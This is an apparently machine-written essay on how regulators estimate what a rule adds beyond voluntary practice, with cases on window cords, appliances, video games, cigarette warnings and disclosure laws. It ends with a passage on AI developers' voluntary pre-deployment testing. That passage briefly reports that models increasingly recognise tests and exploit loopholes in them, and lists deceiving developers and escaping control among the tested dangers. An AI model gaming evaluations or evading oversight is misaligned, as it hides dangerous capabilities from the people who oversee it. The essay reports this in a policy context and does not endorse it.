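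They also estimated about 8.1 deaths a year nationally by attributing 35% of all accidental strangulations of children under five to window cords, a share taken from a 2002 study. Because the share is fixed, this method cannot show a decline caused by better voluntary standards. The Commission defended the estimate by pointing out that its own reports gave a similar average of 7.8 deaths a year and that no commenter had offered better data. It also warned against reading a trend into the annual counts, because reports arrive late. While the Commission was writing the rule, the number of known deaths rose from three to eight for 2020 and from zero to six for 2021.

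The products themselves provided stronger evidence. The 2018 standard limited the default cord on a custom blind to 40% of the blind's height. On a 60-inch blind, that is 24 inches when the blind is down, but the cord can reach 84 inches when the blind is raised. Eight inches is enough to encircle a baby's neck. The standard also allowed looped cords if a device fixed to the wall held them tight. Staff found that a probe the size of a child's head could still get through some of those loops, and customers often did not attach the device to the wall. A product could therefore meet the standard in full and still strangle a child, regardless of how old the blinds in the accident reports were.

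The voluntary standard was also changing while the Commission was working on its rule. In January 2022, the month the Commission proposed the rule, the trade association presented revisions that would end free-hanging cords on custom products. The Commission found the draft inadequate because it still allowed loops held by wall devices and cords that extended up to 36 inches when pulled. The association published the new standard in December 2022, less than a month after the Commission published its rule, and the standard took effect in June 2024.

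### What the court struck down

The trade association challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September 2023 the judges vacated the rule but upheld the Commission's finding that the voluntary standard was inadequate. Judge Pan wrote that the Commission had taken the permissible position that the risk should be eliminated, not just reduced. If the Commission may aim for no strangulations at all, it can find almost any standard that leaves a reachable cord on the product inadequate, however many firms follow it.

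The judges vacated the rule on three other grounds. The first was that the Commission had not published the accident reports it used to estimate how many injuries the rule would prevent, not even with names and medical details removed. It gave the association a summary spreadsheet only after the lawsuit began. The association could have used the reports to dispute the baseline. It had argued, for example, that high numbers in 2009 and 2010 might reflect a type of Roman shade that it had already dealt with by amending its standard. If so, the Commission was counting injuries of a kind that voluntary action had since prevented.

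The second ground was an error in the Commission's cost estimate. The Commission had estimated the percentage by which the rule would raise manufacturing costs, then applied it to average prices. Nearly all of those prices were for stock products, although the rule covered only custom ones, which cost more. The Commission put the rule's costs at $54.4 million a year or more and its benefits at about $23 million, though another of its findings gives $31.6 million. Using custom prices would have widened the gap. The Commission had argued that parents might value a child's life above the standard figure for an adult, but the judges could not accept that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs when the cost estimate was wrong.

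The third ground was the compliance date. The Commission gave the industry 180 days to comply because one manufacturer had said this was enough time. At least 401 commenters, the Small Business Administration and the Commission's staff had said it was too short. Staff had advised that waiting one or two years would reduce safety only slightly, because old blinds would hang in people's homes for years anyway. The Commission also argued that manufacturers had known about its proposal for a year. Pan rejected this reasoning because firms have no duty to comply with a proposal. Firms often do act on proposals, as the association's own revisions suggest, and an analyst should count that effect, but an agency cannot assume that firms were obliged to act.

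After the ruling, the Window Covering Manufacturers Association said that its standard had significantly reduced accidents and that the Commission had bypassed the process set out in the Act. Consumer groups disagreed. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) said that the voluntary process had failed families for more than two decades, and that custom products still had the deadly designs that the industry had removed from stock products in 2018.

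Both could be partly right, since the voluntary standard improved a good deal, often under pressure. The Commission agreed in 2014 to consider a mandatory standard and formally opened the process in 2015, three years before the industry dropped cords from stock products. If the Commission tries again on custom products, it will have to measure a new rule against the voluntary standard that took effect in June 2024. That rule would add less than it would have in 2022, perhaps partly because the 2022 rule caused the improvement.

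### Refrigerators and a forecast of better ones

Unlike the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which has to justify issuing a rule, the US Department of Energy in the 1980s had to justify not issuing one. Under a 1975 law, officials set voluntary efficiency targets for household appliances and would impose standards only if manufacturers were going to miss them. In 1978 Congress dropped that condition and told the department to set mandatory standards for a list of appliances. The department could decline only if a standard would not save a significant amount of energy, was not technologically feasible or was not economically justified.

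In 1982 and 1983, under President Reagan, the department decided that no standard was justified for most of the main appliances. One reason was a forecast that rising energy prices would lead manufacturers to make more efficient models and households to buy them, so a standard would save little energy. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, was among those who sued.

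In *NRDC v. Herrington* (1985), the D.C. Circuit held that the department had set the threshold for "significant" savings too high, because Congress had meant to rule out only standards whose savings were "genuinely trivial". It also found the department's supporting analysis inadequate and sent the decisions back. Under this ruling, the department could still cite a forecast of voluntary improvement as a reason not to set a standard, but it would have to show that a standard would add only trivial savings to those the market would achieve without one.

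The no-standard decisions also had a problem with the baseline. The department compared a federal standard with an unregulated market, but in some states the realistic alternative was a state standard. Under the 1978 law, a federal decision that no standard was justified could block states from setting their own. Such a decision could therefore leave appliances less efficient than if the department had made no decision.

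Manufacturers facing different state standards came to prefer a single national set, and they negotiated one with environmental groups. Congress enacted it as the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act of 1987, which wrote the first standards into the statute and barred the Department of Energy from weakening standards later.

### The case without new standards

The department now includes voluntary improvement in its estimates by modelling a "no-new-standards case". Analysts first estimate how many units people will buy each year over 30 years, and how sales divide between efficiency levels today. They then project how the shares will change without a new standard, using past trends and the effect of programmes such as Energy Star, the government's voluntary label for efficient products. Finally, they model the same sales with the standard, usually assuming that sales that would have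 fallen below it move up to it and the rest stay where they are. The difference in energy use between the two cases is the standard's estimated saving.

The assumed trend can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose people buy 100 refrigerators a year, and 40 of them already meet a proposed standard. If that share would never change, the standard improves 60 refrigerators a year, or 1,800 over 30 years. If the share would rise by four percentage points a year without a standard, the number improved falls from 60 in the first year to 56 in the second and reaches zero in the sixteenth, for a total of 480. In that case, about three quarters of the first total is deadweight.

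How much energy counts as significant remained in dispute. In 2020 the department set a minimum of 0.3 quadrillion British thermal units saved over 30 years or a 10% cut in the product's energy use, but withdrew it at the end of 2021. Any fixed threshold makes the baseline more important, because a slightly more optimistic forecast of how efficient products would become without the standard can push its estimated savings below the threshold.

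A later court decision, on large gas and oil boilers for commercial buildings, faulted the department for the opposite error, underestimating what the market would do without a rule. For this equipment, the law starts from a standard written by ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers. The department may set a stricter standard only if it has "clear and convincing evidence" that doing so would save significant additional energy and would be feasible and economically justified.

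To estimate who would gain from a stricter standard, the department's model assigned boilers to buildings at random in the scenario without that standard. Gas utilities and their trade groups objected that owners do not choose at random. Suppose that an efficient boiler would save money in 50 of 100 buildings and lose money in the other 50, and that 50 owners would buy one without a mandate. If owners choose well, those 50 are the ones who save money, and a mandate affects only the 50 who would lose money. If they choose at random, about 25 of the 50 buildings affected by the mandate would save money. The random model can therefore attribute large savings to the standard that owners would have obtained without it.

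The department reasonably replied that landlords may choose cheap boilers because their tenants pay the gas bills, and that some owners don't compare running costs at all, so owners don't make every profitable investment on their own. This supports a model in which some owners choose badly, but it doesn't justify assuming that the economics have no influence on the choice. In *American Public Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2022), the D.C. Circuit found that the department had not answered the objection properly and asked it for a better explanation. The judges found the new explanation inadequate too, and vacated the standard in 2023.

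The amount of voluntary conduct needed to block a rule therefore differs within one department. For household appliances after *Herrington*, voluntary conduct could block a rule only if it left trivial savings for the rule to achieve. For commercial boilers, the industry standard stays in place unless the department has unusually strong evidence against it, and a rule can fail because the department's evidence about what owners would do on their own is weak.

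### Video games and the "modest gap"

The burden is heaviest when a rule restricts speech. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. The industry already rated games by age through the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which it founded in 1994 while senators were threatening legislation. Games rated M are for players 17 and over, and many retailers had a policy of not selling them to younger children.

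The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Because the law restricted speech based on its content, California had to show that the law addressed an actual problem, that the state had a compelling interest in solving it, and that the law was narrowly drawn to do so. Uncertain evidence was not enough to meet this burden. The majority found that the studies California cited showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on aggression, similar to the effects of other media that the state did not restrict.

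California also argued that the law helped parents control what their children played. The majority replied that the rating system already did much of this, and that "filling the remaining modest gap" could hardly be a compelling interest. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had measured the gap by sending unaccompanied teenagers into shops to try to buy restricted products. In 2000, 85% of them were able to buy an M-rated game. By 2008 the figure was 20%, which Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought was still too high. The majority answered that some gap was unavoidable, citing a study in which about 18% of retailers sold alcohol to underage buyers despite the legal ban. It wrote that a state does not have a compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goal.

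The majority's comparison with alcohol is shrewd counterfactual reasoning because it measures voluntary compliance against what a legal ban achieves elsewhere, rather than against perfect compliance. On those figures, a law might have added almost nothing. The comparison is loose, since the two surveys measured different things and shops might treat a ban on games differently. But under this test, California had to supply better evidence, and it did not.

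Voluntary compliance of about 90% was too low to block the federal safety standard for bunk beds, while compliance of about 80% helped to defeat California's video game law. The severity of the harm explains part of the difference, and so does the legal burden. The safety regulator could treat the remaining 10% as a reason to act, whereas California had to show that the remaining 20% mattered enough to justify restricting speech.

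Breyer also made the anticipation argument, warning that the industry might go back to its old habits now that the ruling had reduced the threat of regulation. When the Federal Trade Commission repeated its test in 2012, the year after the decision, 13% of the teenagers bought an M-rated game, the same as in its previous survey. The threat of a law may have helped to start the rating system, but shops did not quickly abandon it when the threat receded. The survey doesn't cover later years, when downloads replaced much of the trade in shops.

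A later decision allowed a state to regulate despite a private alternative. In 2023 Texas required websites with a substantial amount of sexual material harmful to minors to check visitors' ages. The sites' representatives argued that parents could install filtering software instead, an argument that had succeeded against a federal law in 2004. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law. It reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, so a less demanding test applied. Texas had to show that the law advanced an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It did not have to show that the law was the least restrictive option, so the existence of filters was not enough to defeat it. In *Brown*, by contrast, the Court had found that children had a right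 to buy the games.

### Cigarette warnings and an effect near zero

A government can also weaken its case for a rule by honestly estimating the rule's effect. In 2009 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require cigarette packets to carry colour images illustrating the dangers of smoking. The FDA issued nine images in 2011, which would have covered the top half of both sides of each packet. Packets already had written warnings, and most smokers knew that smoking was dangerous, so the question was what the images would add.

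FDA's economists compared the change in Canada's smoking rate after it introduced graphic warnings at the end of 2000 with the change in the United States, a form of difference-in-differences, and adjusted for cigarette taxes. They estimated that the warnings would reduce the US smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, and acknowledged that this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. FDA still estimated that the warnings would mean about 213,000 fewer smokers in 2013, and it valued the benefits well above the costs.

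In *R.J. Reynolds v. FDA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit struck down the images by two votes to one. The majority required FDA to show with substantial evidence that the images would directly advance its goal of reducing smoking. The clearest evidence that they would not was FDA's own estimate of their effect, which was close to zero. A small, uncertain effect can justify a cheap rule in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but here FDA had the burden of proof, and its estimate did not meet it.

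Jidong Huang, Frank Chaloupka and Geoffrey Fong (2014) showed in *Tobacco Control* that FDA's estimate was highly sensitive to the period and variables it used. Using the same comparison of Canada and the United States, they found that Canada's picture warnings had reduced smoking by 2.9 to 4.7 percentage points, at least 33 times FDA's figure. But Canada strengthened other tobacco policies at around the same time, so some of that reduction may be due to those policies rather than the warnings. The comparison cannot show whether the true effect is tiny or large. FDA lost the case because it had the burden of proof and had published the lower figure.

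Two later decisions eased that burden for some mandatory labels. In *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014), a case about labels showing where meat came from, the full D.C. Circuit rejected part of the reasoning in *R.J. Reynolds*. Courts had developed a more lenient test of compulsory factual statements for laws against misleading advertising, and the D.C. Circuit held that this test could also apply when the government had other reasons for requiring the information. Under that test, a government mainly has to show that the required statement is factual and uncontroversial, is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, and does not impose an undue burden.

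FDA also changed the outcome it promised. Its new rule, issued in 2020 with 11 pictures, aimed to improve the public's understanding of the harms of smoking rather than reduce the smoking rate. FDA chose warnings about less familiar conditions and tested whether people learned something new from them. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that these warnings were compatible with free speech under the more lenient test, which did not require FDA to show that anyone would stop smoking. An agency can more easily measure what people already know than estimate how many would smoke without the rule, and it can more easily show an effect on knowledge. But knowledge matters here largely because it may lead people to smoke less. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule again, this time because FDA had probably gone beyond the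 set of warnings that Congress had authorised.

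## Mandatory disclosure by firms that already disclosed

The FDA could defend its second set of cigarette warnings by showing that people learned something new from them. That defence is harder for a law that makes firms disclose facts about themselves, because a firm with good news already has a reason to publish it. Some economists have argued that firms with mediocre news will then publish too, which would leave a disclosure law with almost nothing to add. Researchers have tested this argument in studies of share prices, salad dressing and restaurant kitchens, where many firms disclosed before a law required it.

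### Why firms might disclose everything unprompted

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument that firms will disclose their quality without being required to, through a process economists call unravelling. Suppose five firms sell sauce in jars that look alike. If buyers knew the quality of each, they would pay $10 for the best and $8, $6, $4 and $2 for the others. If no firm discloses anything, buyers pay the average, $6. The firms with the $10 and $8 sauces can therefore gain by proving their quality. Buyers then know that the other jars are worth $6, $4 and $2, and will pay only $4 for a jar without proof. The $6 firm now gains by disclosing, which lowers the price of an unproven jar to $3, so the $4 firm gains by disclosing too. The last firm stays silent, but buyers can work out that its sauce is worth $2, so they would learn nothing new from a law that made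 all five firms disclose.

Small changes to the example stop the process early. If proof costs $1.50 a jar, the $4 firm keeps $2.50 if it discloses and gets $3 if it stays silent. If proof is free but half the buyers overlook a missing label and assume the jar is worth the average $6, while the other half pay $3, a silent firm gets $4.50 on average. The $4 firm again has no reason to disclose.

| Assumption | Firms that disclose | Price of a silent firm's jar | What a mandate changes |
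|---|---|---|---|
| Proof is free and buyers notice silence | $10, $8, $6, $4 | $2 | Nothing |
| Proof costs $1.50 a jar | $10, $8, $6 | $3 | The two worst firms get $4 and $2, and each pays for proof |
| Half of buyers overlook silence | $10, $8, $6 | $4.50 | The two worst firms get $4 and $2 |

In the second row, the mandate has an effect but may have no benefit. It forces two firms to spend $1.50 a jar to prove that their sauce is poor, which is worthwhile only if buyers then make better choices or the firms improve the sauce. In the third row, the worst firm loses the most because it had been selling its sauce for more than twice what it was worth.

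Full unravelling therefore requires firms to know their own quality and be able to prove it at little or no cost. Buyers must know that firms have this information, notice when one withholds it, and draw the right conclusion. They must also agree on what counts as better quality and be willing to pay for it. Disclosure must not hurt a firm in other ways, such as by helping its rivals or exposing it to lawsuits. These conditions often fail. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, treats sellers' failure to disclose everything voluntarily as one of the main problems for the theory.

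### Listed companies and the Securities Exchange Act

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required companies listed on US stock exchanges to file regular financial reports with a new regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Many already published much of this information. The New York Stock Exchange had adopted disclosure requirements for listed companies before 1933, and a federal agency required railways to report, so disclosure before the Act was voluntary only in the sense that federal securities law did not require it.

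George Benston, an economist at the University of Rochester, used this overlap to test the Act in a 1973 article. Nearly all the companies he studied on the New York Stock Exchange already published their net income, and about three in five published their sales. The Act forced only the remaining companies to start publishing sales. If investors valued the new information, the share prices of those companies should have behaved differently from those of companies that already published sales. Benston found no measurable difference and concluded that the Act's reporting requirements had been of little value to investors.

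Benston's comparison has the same weakness as the comparisons of firms inside and outside the 33/50 programme. It can detect the effect of publishing sales for the first time, but not an effect shared by firms that already published sales and firms that didn't. For example, the Act also gave the SEC power to enforce accounting standards, which could have made every listed company's figures more believable, including those it had published for years.

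There is some evidence that it did. In *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, Binz and Graham looked at how share prices reacted just around earnings announcements, since a figure that investors trust should move prices more than one they doubt. Announcements carried more information after the Act, and the increase was larger for the firms they classed as affected than for their comparison firms. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020), they credited both mandatory disclosure and stricter enforcement. The result is compatible with Benston's, because a company can publish its profit every year without a mandate and still leave investors unsure whether to believe it.

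Earlier researchers had mostly studied share returns over longer periods, and generally found that average returns did not change but prices became less volatile. George Stigler, who studied the 1933 law on new share issues, thought volatility fell mostly because very risky shares had disappeared from the market. If so, one effect of disclosure law was to keep some companies from selling shares at all. Stigler did not count this as a gain, because a risky company is not necessarily fraudulent.

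### Companies that Congress covered later

The 1934 Act's disclosure duties did not cover companies whose shares traded "over the counter", meaning through dealers instead of on an exchange. In 1964 Congress extended the duties to the larger ones, requiring them, among other things, to file regular accounts, give shareholders information before votes, and report share dealings by directors and other insiders. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) measured what happened to these companies' share prices.

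The 1964 law required more change from some over-the-counter companies than from others, because some were already filing accounts with the SEC after selling shares to the public. Greenstone and colleagues therefore grouped the companies by how much the law required them to add. They compared these companies with unaffected companies on the two main exchanges that were similar in size and in the ratio of accounting value to market value.

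From the law's first proposal until it took effect, shares of the most affected companies returned between 11.5 and 22.1 percentage points more than shares of comparison companies, depending on the method. In the weeks around the announcement that a company had begun to comply, the extra return was about 3.5%. Investors therefore seem to have valued the new requirements and to have responded mostly before any company had to comply.

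The larger figure is less reliable because it covers a long period in which other events could have favoured the same companies. The 3.5% is harder to attribute to other causes because it comes from a few weeks around an event that happened at different companies at different times. Neither figure measures the benefit to the economy. Greenstone and colleagues could not determine how much of the shareholders' gain came at the expense of insiders, who may have profited from knowing more than other investors.

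Benston reached the opposite conclusion from Greenstone and colleagues about similar duties, largely because the companies they studied differed in how much they already disclosed. Even Benston's "non-disclosing" companies had published their income and obeyed the exchange's rules, so the 1934 Act only added a sales figure to reports that investors already had. The companies most affected by the 1964 law had been under no comparable duty and had to begin several kinds of disclosure at once. The SEC's additional thirty years of experience by 1964 and the researchers' different methods could also have contributed. The 1964 result still shows that not all large companies had disclosed fully without a law.

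### Salad dressing before and after nutrition labels

Food labels come closer to meeting the conditions for unravelling. A manufacturer can measure fat cheaply, the government can punish a false claim, and shoppers compare packets side by side. US Department of Agriculture economists Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff wrote in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?* that competition leads manufacturers to label the attributes buyers want and to pay outside certifiers to make the claims believable.

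The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made nutrition labels compulsory on most packaged food. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressing using label information and supermarket checkout data from before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a nutrition label, and most higher-fat dressings did not. Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts this pattern for the top of the market. A shopper who knew the pattern could infer that an unlabelled dressing was probably not low in fat.

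Shoppers could not tell from that inference how much fat the dressing contained. Mathios found wide variation among the dressings without labels, and those with the most fat lost significant sales once their makers had to disclose it. This resembles the third row of the sauce table, in which buyers had been overestimating the worst product. Shoppers were also becoming more interested in low-fat food in these years, which would have reduced sales of the same dressings, so labels may not explain the whole decline.

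Many manufacturers already met the labeling requirement before it became law, so a regulator who counted existing labels might have underestimated what a mandate could do. The law changed little for low-fat dressings, which already carried the required labels. The change came in products whose makers had the strongest reason not to disclose voluntarily. The law could also have led manufacturers to alter their recipes, an effect that sales figures for existing products do not show. Golan and colleagues expected that mandatory labels might at first change what manufacturers produce more than what consumers choose, because a manufacturer may prefer cutting the fat to disclosing the amount.

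### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The share and salad dressing studies compare periods before and after a mandate. Los Angeles County allows a rarer comparison, because for a time the same information was compulsory in some places and optional in others.

In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens in Los Angeles County. A month later the county's board voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades, and the ordinance took effect on 16 January 1998. County inspectors had scored restaurants out of 100 for years, but customers rarely saw the scores. From that date, every restaurant received a standard card after its next inspection, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80–89 and a C for 70–79. The county's 88 incorporated cities could choose whether to require restaurants to post the card. In cities that had not yet done so, restaurants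 received the same card from the same inspectors but did not have to post it.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated the effect of restaurant hygiene grade cards separately for places with mandatory and voluntary posting. They used inspection records and confidential sales tax data for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, along with data on hospital admissions for digestive illnesses across California.

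| Estimated change after cards began | Mandatory posting | Voluntary posting |
|---|---|---|
| Average hygiene score | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Hospital admissions for foodborne illness | −20% | −13% |

These figures separate the effect of issuing cards from the effect of requiring restaurants to post them. Scores rose by 3.25 points where posting was voluntary, so the requirement added about 1.15 points, or roughly a quarter of the total. That difference was significant only at the 90% confidence level, and it lost significance when Jin and Leslie changed the form of the regression.

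The hygiene scores alone suggest that a voluntary scheme can achieve most of what a mandate does, but the revenue figures are evidence against unravelling as the reason. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Under mandatory posting, revenue rose 5.7% for A restaurants and 0.7% for B restaurants, and fell about 1% for C restaurants. Under voluntary posting, the gains of A, B and C restaurants, and of those whose grade was missing, were statistically indistinguishable, so customers were evidently not treating a missing card as a sign of a bad grade. Jin and Leslie suggest that press coverage had stressed the mandate without explaining that it did not apply everywhere, so customers assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. A restaurant with a B could hide its card and profit from the misunderstanding.

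Hygiene improved almost as much under voluntary posting as under mandatory posting, even though voluntary posting gave restaurants so little reward for an A. One likely reason is that restaurants expected posting to become mandatory, since most cities that had not adopted the ordinance at the start did so within a year. Part of the improvement under voluntary posting may therefore be due to the mandate, and Jin and Leslie warn that their results are not strong evidence for or against unravelling.

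When posting is voluntary, the best restaurants may also choose not to post their grades. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of another restaurant grading scheme, found that the better A restaurants tended not to show their grades, while weaker A restaurants and better B restaurants did. The researchers suggest that a restaurant with a strong reputation does not need to show its grade, and that leaving it out sets the restaurant apart from those that do. Customers then cannot safely assume that a restaurant with no posted grade did badly, because it may be one of the best.

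After the cards began, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, probably because some inspectors overlooked a violation to spare a restaurant a B. But Jin and Leslie found that inspectors also deducted about 19% fewer points for violations that are hard to overlook, such as bad ventilation, broken lavatories and walls in poor repair. Restaurants therefore seem to have made some real improvements, although the average score overstates them.

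### The hospital figures fall apart

The 20% fall in hospital admissions became the study's best-known result because it suggested that a card in a window had kept people from becoming seriously ill. Later researchers disputed this result.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, added more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before the restaurant grade cards, and that illness fell sharply across the region in 1998. Placebo tests on other Southern California counties, where restaurant grading had not changed, showed the same "effect" as in Los Angeles. The drop in illness originally attributed to the cards came from the end of the outbreak.

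Ho and colleagues also criticised the design of Jin and Leslie's study, which compared foodborne with other digestive illnesses, in Los Angeles and in the rest of California, before and after the cards. They argued that Jin and Leslie had set up this comparison incorrectly and left out the most common foodborne germ after salmonella. A few outbreaks account for most hospital cases, so a study of a few years can easily find an effect that does not exist. Designs that avoid such false positives had too little statistical power to detect even a large real effect. These data therefore cannot show whether the cards reduced illness.

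In a reply in the same journal, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. But they reported that the fall was pronounced only against central and northern California, and insignificant against the rest of Southern California. Neighbouring counties are the more natural comparison if a regional outbreak was ending. They would be a poor one if the cards had also improved hygiene there, for example because restaurant chains changed their routines in every branch. But a spillover that large would be surprising from a rule in force for only a year, and the outbreak explanation does not require one.

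Because the hospital results are so uncertain, the gap between 20% and 13% is weak evidence of what compulsory posting adds to voluntary posting. This uncertainty does not affect the evidence on revenue, which does not rely on illness data, or the evidence that structural violations fell.

### The value of a standard format

Before 1998, a clean restaurant could post its inspection score in the window, but none seemed to, which puzzled Jin and Leslie. They thought the reason might have been the lack of a standard county card. A homemade poster reading "94" means little to customers who do not know the scale or what other restaurants scored. A common format makes a good grade worth showing. If they are right, a government can get part of a mandate's effect by measuring quality and issuing certificates, even if firms can choose whether to display them.

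Where people see information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, reports that posting hygiene scores the city had already collected on Yelp cut customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for restaurants with poor scores cut them by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. The inspections and the law had not changed, and neither step should have had any effect if customers had already known the scores.

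Reputation can encourage good hygiene even without grade cards. An article in the magazine *Choices* reports that, before grading began in Los Angeles, chain restaurants had better hygiene on average than independent ones because chains had a reputation to protect. Franchised branches did worse than chain-owned ones, which suggests that some franchisees relied on the chain's reputation without helping to maintain it. A disclosure rule probably adds more where a firm can benefit from other firms' reputations than where its reputation already depends on its own conduct.

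### Where a mandate's effect lies

In all these cases, the firms that had not disclosed voluntarily were not a random sample of the market. They included makers of the fattiest salad dressings and over-the-counter companies that had kept their accounts from the public. The proportion of firms that already disclose is therefore a poor guide to what a mandate adds. A large effect on a few firms can disappear in the average, as it can for the dirtiest air monitors in a county. An evaluator has to separately measure the effect on firms that had not disclosed, as Mathios did for salad dressings and Greenstone and colleagues did for over-the-counter companies.

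A mandate can make figures more reliable or easier to compare even when firms already disclose them. The 1934 Act could have made earnings announcements more informative in this way, although nearly every listed company already reported its earnings. These gains come from enforcement and common standards, so a law that only requires what firms already do, without checking the figures or setting a format, is unlikely to produce them.

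A mandate adds nothing if buyers already infer the right answer from a firm's silence, as in the first row of the sauce table, or if every affected firm already publishes the required figure in a form people trust. Benston's sales figures may come close to this second case, at least for the investors who set share prices. A mandate also has no effect on buyers' choices if they never see the information, however many firms comply. This was roughly true of the San Francisco hygiene scores before they appeared on Yelp.

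## What AI developers evaluate without being required to

Several leading AI developers test new models for dangerous capabilities before release and publish much of what they find, just as most large listed companies published their earnings before the Securities Exchange Act required it. To estimate what a law requiring such tests would add, a regulator has to know which developers already run them, how good the tests are, and whether developers would keep running them without a law. Finding out who publishes results is fairly easy. There is less evidence on whether developers would keep testing, and most of it is about their written policies, which may differ from what they do.

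Laws in California and the European Union have begun to require parts of this practice, so the best evidence of what developers do by choice comes from the years before those laws.

### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside body runs on a model before its release. Developers mostly test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, help carry out cyberattacks, speed up AI research beyond people's ability to check it, or deceive its developers and escape their control. Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that describes which capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has them.

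Testers try to find the most a model can do. A released model refuses many harmful requests, so they often use a version without those refusals, give it tools such as a web browser, and let it attempt each task many times. If they make too little effort, they will underestimate how dangerous the model would be in the hands of a determined user.

According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.5 on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It also compared the model's answers about laboratory procedures with those of 12 scientists with PhDs, and had the model attack 15 simulated computer networks and search for new flaws in widely used software. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.5 had reached the "High" level in biology and cybersecurity, at which its framework calls for extra safeguards.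 It rated the model below "Critical" in cybersecurity because the model could not build a complete working attack on well-defended real software by itself.

Some of these decisions depend heavily on judgement. When Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.7 could automate AI research, it checked whether the pace of AI progress had doubled for a sustained period. It also relied on its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its framework, to judge whether the model could replace senior researchers. Another officer could have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

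Developers run most of these tests themselves but also use outside testers, including private organisations such as Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute both tested GPT-5.5. The UK institute also tested whether Opus 4.7 could attack a simulated corporate network.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to test their models before and after release, according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (2026). CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and said its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI had found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. Those patches are evidence that outside testing improves products, although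 the companies might have found some of the flaws themselves.

The agreements depend on the government's continued interest and the developers' consent. Forbes notes that the Trump administration spent much of the previous year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety arrangements, then rebuilt a form of early testing under pressure over national security. Anyone who includes CAISI's tests in a baseline is therefore assuming the policy will not reverse again.

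Outside testers also have limited independence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay theirs. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Tests that finish after internal use has begun reveal little about the risks of that use, even if they precede public release.

The tests are becoming less informative. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of 35 standard hacking challenges, so that set can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A developer can therefore run every test it promised and still learn too little about what its model can do.

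### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to have both staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. The companies made the commitments expecting regulation, and said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

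Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero.

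A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. A company that protected its weights but published nothing about it also scored zero, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

The scores also don't measure what the pledge changed. Suppose one company met 24 indicators before signing and 25 afterwards, while another went from 6 to 12. The first would score 83% and the second 40%, although the pledge may have had much more effect on the second. Wang and colleagues found that public information left it highly uncertain what companies had done to fulfil the commitments, and that the White House had created no way to monitor them. They recommended that signatories publish reports, partly to clarify whether the commitments had changed their behaviour.

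### Who tests and publishes in 2026

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on each developer's flagship model. The table shows which developers publish a framework and which dangers they reported testing for.

| Developer and model | Framework | Dangers with published test results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, deception, manipulation of people |
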